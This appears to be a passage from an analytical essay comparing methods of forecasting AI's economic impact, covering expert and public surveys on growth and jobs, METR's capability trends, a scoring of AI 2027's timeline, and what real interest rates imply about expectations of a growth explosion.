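- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and shrinks years of research into months or days. Robots can work in any home or factory.

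AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The descriptions cover what AI can do, but not how widely firms use it. Respondents then forecast growth taking all their uncertainty into account, and again assuming slow, moderate and rapid progress in turn. The table leaves out the growth forecasts for slow and moderate progress. The odds are averages and the growth rates are medians.

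| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of slow progress | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Odds of moderate progress | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Odds of rapid progress | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–29 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Yearly growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
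| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

The median forecast among economists and AI experts combined is 4 percent growth in 2045–49 under rapid progress, about as fast as the US economy grew between 1951 and 1973. Even the 2.5 percent forecast is higher than most official and private forecasts for 2025–29, which are around 2 percent.

The odds already look out of date. A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main study. By METR's measure, AI can now complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so the software part of the "slow" description seems to have come true about four years early. Real freelance jobs are messier than METR's tasks, however, and the description also includes robots. The February panel's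 growth forecasts were barely higher than the main study's, so raising the odds of rapid progress would not change the expected growth much.

The 2.5 percent median is a poor measure of the chance of an explosion, because a median doesn't reflect how extreme the unlikely outcomes are. Suppose an economist accepts the average odds in the table and the economists' median growth rates for slow and moderate progress, but expects 15 percent growth if progress is rapid. Her average forecast would be about 4.1 percent, yet her median could still be 2.5 percent. The forecasts that assume rapid progress are therefore much more informative. They also vary a lot, and a quarter of the AI experts expected growth of 10 percent or more in 2045–49 if progress is rapid.

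Economists expect people to leave the workforce gradually. If AI progress is rapid, they expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 55 percent in 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that decline, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They expect unemployment to rise only to 6 percent, compared with 11.9 percent in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, but people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. Together, the two medians imply that about 52 percent of adults would have a job, down from 60 percent in 2025.

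Economists also disagree with that scenario about which workers lose out. If AI progresses rapidly, they expect office work to keep its share of the workforce, while construction, manufacturing and mining shrink from 13 to 8 percent by 2050. In the Anthropic Institute's model, which has no capable robots, electricians and builders do well.

### Bottlenecks or habit

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, lists several reasons economists gave for expecting modest growth: slow adoption, shortages of chips and energy, an ageing population, trade wars and political unrest. Some economists doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

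Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecasts well, since economists expect AI to assist with only 24 percent of working hours that year under rapid progress. It explains the 2045–49 forecasts much less well, because by then AI would have been able to outperform people at most work for at least 15 years and would be assisting with 62 percent of working hours.

The tasks that AI still can't do could explain economists' forecasts for 2045–49, but mainly if robotics advances more slowly than office automation. Jones and Tonetti's model implies that making office work free would raise GDP by 18 to 48 percent. Spread over 25 years, that adds 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points of growth a year. The economists' forecasts are 1.5 points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, which is within that range. Some respondents may have had slower robotics in mind, since those who departed from the scenario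 descriptions mostly assumed faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics.

Growth of 3.5 percent is much harder to justify if the robots arrive as described. Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation gives low growth for decades, but it assumes that automation continues at its historical pace, which contradicts the rapid scenario. To forecast 3.5 percent, a forecaster would have to expect either that most of the new abilities will go unused for 20 years, perhaps because of laws or unrest, or that the few remaining human tasks will hold back almost everything else.

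The other explanation is that respondents relied too heavily on past growth. The survey displayed a chart of past growth next to each question, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled the forecasts towards the historical rate. Superforecasters gave historical growth as the main reason for their forecasts. Forecasting from past growth works well in most years, but it would have failed to predict the Industrial Revolution.

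### Asking the public for the ingredients

A second survey offers a rough check on this because its questions didn't cover growth. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults between August 11 and 23, 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it at work, how much time it would save, whether AI would work alone, and how long someone displaced by AI would need to find a job in a new occupation. They then put each person's answers into the Anthropic Institute's model.

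About a quarter of adults think AI can already build and maintain a software product. Just over half expect AI to run a small online business without employees by 2030. Thirty-nine percent expect AI to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030, while 40 percent say it never will.

In the median answers, AI can handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, people use it for 40 percent of what it can do, and it cuts the time for a suitable task by a third. Respondents expect a displaced worker to search for a job for about eight months instead of the usual three. They disagree widely about how much time AI will save, with about 30 percent expecting no savings and 49 percent expecting it to save at least half.

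For the 3,259 people who answered every question, the model's median result for 2030 is GDP 8.6 percent above the no-AI path and unemployment of 4.6 percent, close to the substantial scenario. The answers of the middle half of respondents imply GDP gains of 3 to 19 percent.

An 8.6 percent gain by 2030 means average growth of about 3.7 percent a year from 2025. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for that growth rate directly, the median answer was 2.4 percent. Many people therefore seem to hold beliefs about AI that imply more growth than they would predict if asked. This supports the idea that familiar growth rates anchor the direct forecasts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two surveys asked different people at different times, fewer than a third of the adults gave complete answers, and everything they weren't asked about, including how fast investors can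 add machines, came from the model.

### Whether people disagree about AI or about economics

Tom Cunningham, the economist who led the work on self-sustaining acceleration, argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do to the economy. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, 79 percent of the variation came from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a scenario, 16 percent from disagreement between economists about growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3 percent from disagreement about which scenario will happen.

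This counts against Cunningham's view, but less than one would conclude from the numbers alone, because the description of the rapid scenario sets no upper limit on AI's abilities. One economist may picture AI slightly better than the best professionals, and another a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If the second predicts ten times as much growth, the calculation treats the difference as a disagreement about economics, even though the two are imagining different machines.

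### METR's pilot on faster AI research

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot study on the first step in these scenarios, the acceleration of AI research. The median AI expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would be three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 percent.

METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That is a good part of the way to a tripling, with about three years left. One developer's progress doesn't settle the forecast, but both forecasts now look too low, especially the superforecasters' 8 percent.

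A tripling would not show that progress had passed the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set for self-sustaining acceleration, because companies are still adding chips.

### *AI 2027* as a test case

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to test because it gives dates. Its timeline comes from a published model that extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate when AI would match the best human programmers.

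In June 2025 a blogger who uses the name titotal criticized that model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One main target was a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. On such a curve, infinitely many doublings take ten times as long as the first one. If the first takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI starts with 15-minute or 15-second tasks. The choice of curve therefore strongly affected the forecast, and titotal argued that the reasons given for it were weak and that it fitted the earlier data poorly.

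Later data don't settle which curve is right. The task length in METR's figures rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, or 4.75 doublings in 20 months. That rise fits both a constant doubling time of 4.2 months and a first doubling of five months with each later one 10 percent shorter. The constant curve reaches tasks that take a person a year in January 2029, while the accelerating one gets there in early 2028 and becomes infinite in May 2029. METR also made its tasks harder in between, which makes the two figures harder to compare. As titotal correctly argued, the data allow very different futures, and these still include the fast ones.

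Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but defended using rough models for forecasting. In December 2025 he and his co-authors replaced it with a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later, mainly because they assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. In spring 2026, after AI progressed faster than they had expected, they moved their dates earlier. Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

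The authors have also graded their predictions for 2025. They found that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, but measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. For example, the scenario predicted that AI would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025, but the best models solved about 75 percent. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman programmer predicted for March 2027 would arrive about a year late, and the superintelligence predicted for December 2027 would arrive in May 2029. The authors chose which predictions to count and how to weigh them, so an outside grader might have reached a different percentage.

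In 2026 events seem to have caught up with the scenario. METR's estimate for Anthropic can be converted into the scenario's multiplier for algorithmic progress. If AI caused 80 percent of the rise in the speed of progress from 1 to 1.9, and better algorithms make up half of all progress, as the scenario assumes, the multiplier averaged about 2.4 in the year to October. METR's range for the speed of progress, 1.5 to 2.8, gives a multiplier between 1.8 and 3.9. The scenario's own multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. The scenario's prediction that junior programmers would be struggling by late 2026 also looks reasonable, although economists dispute how much of the fall in hiring of young workers is due to AI.

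These results provide little evidence for or against the most dramatic claims. In the scenario, AI doesn't outperform the best programmers until March 2027, and mass job losses don't occur until 2028. Even a scenario that predicts AI research correctly can be wrong about the economy.

### What bond prices imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations may be more careful than survey answers. In *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that an expected explosion in growth should already show up in real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Lenders therefore have to offer them a higher return. In the standard formula,

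real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person

where impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to someone who is getting richer. With impatience at 1 percent and γ at 1, growth of 1 percent gives a real rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Expecting human extinction would also raise rates, because there is no point in saving for a future nobody will see. The three economists support the formula with data from many countries, in which long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth.

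At the end of 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid just under 2 percent, and 30-year ones paid about 2.6 percent. Investors who were confident of a growth explosion would demand much higher rates. If they expected five ordinary years followed by five years of 30 percent growth, a ten-year bond would have to pay about 16.5 percent a year, using the numbers above.

The test is much weaker against someone who thinks an explosion is merely possible. If investors gave the same explosion a 14 percent chance, the bond would pay about 3.1 percent. At those odds, the rapid progress that economists have in mind, which adds 0.8 points to growth, would raise the rate by only a tenth of a point. Ordinary events move rates by more than either possibility would. The ten-year real rate was about −1 percent in 2021 and rose steeply in 2022, when the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation.

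Rates could stay low even if investors expected explosive growth. People who expect AI to take their jobs have good reason to save more, which pushes rates down. The formula leaves this out because it models everyone as one average person. Rates also respond less to growth if γ is below 1. Investors may also be wrong, and the few who know better have little incentive to correct the price, because a bet on higher rates would pay off when they were already rich from the boom, or not at all if AI killed everyone.

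In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term bond rates typically fell after major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard formula, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or became less worried about extreme outcomes such as extinction. Rates would have risen if investors had come to see explosive growth as more likely. But the sample contains few releases, and a release that disappoints investors could lower rates even if they expect a lot from AI in the long run.

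The Anthropic Institute's model leaves out the link between growth and interest rates. In the extreme scenario, growth rises by more than 13 percentage points, yet the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say that adding an equation for the link could raise the return substantially. If savers demanded a much higher return, firms would build fewer machines, and both GDP and wages would rise less than in the scenario.

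### What each method can show

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Varying a model's assumptions | Which assumptions drive the result | Can't show which values are true, or the effect of anything the model omits |
| Conditional forecasts | Whether people disagree about AI's abilities or about its effects | People may picture different things, or stay too close to the past |
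| Scoring dated predictions | Whether events are keeping to a scenario's schedule | The most important predictions come due last |
| Market prices | Whether investors as a group are confident of an explosion | Can't detect a modest chance of one, and many other things move prices |

Varying the assumptions is most useful for deciding what to measure. In the extreme scenario, for example, whether the average wage ends up above or below the no-AI path depends on how easily investors can add machines (the elasticity of capital supply). A survey of opinions about AI would not have revealed this, because few people have a view on that elasticity.

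Scoring can prove a forecaster wrong, and the Forecasting Research Institute plans to score its respondents as their dates arrive. The first forecasts for 2030 can't be scored for years, but researchers could test the anchoring explanation now. They could ask the same economists for a growth rate and for the inputs a model needs to calculate one, and show the chart of past growth to a randomly chosen half of them. If the economists who didn't see the chart forecast faster growth, or if the inputs implied much faster growth than the direct answers, the 4 percent figure would be a poor guide to what experts' own beliefs about AI imply.
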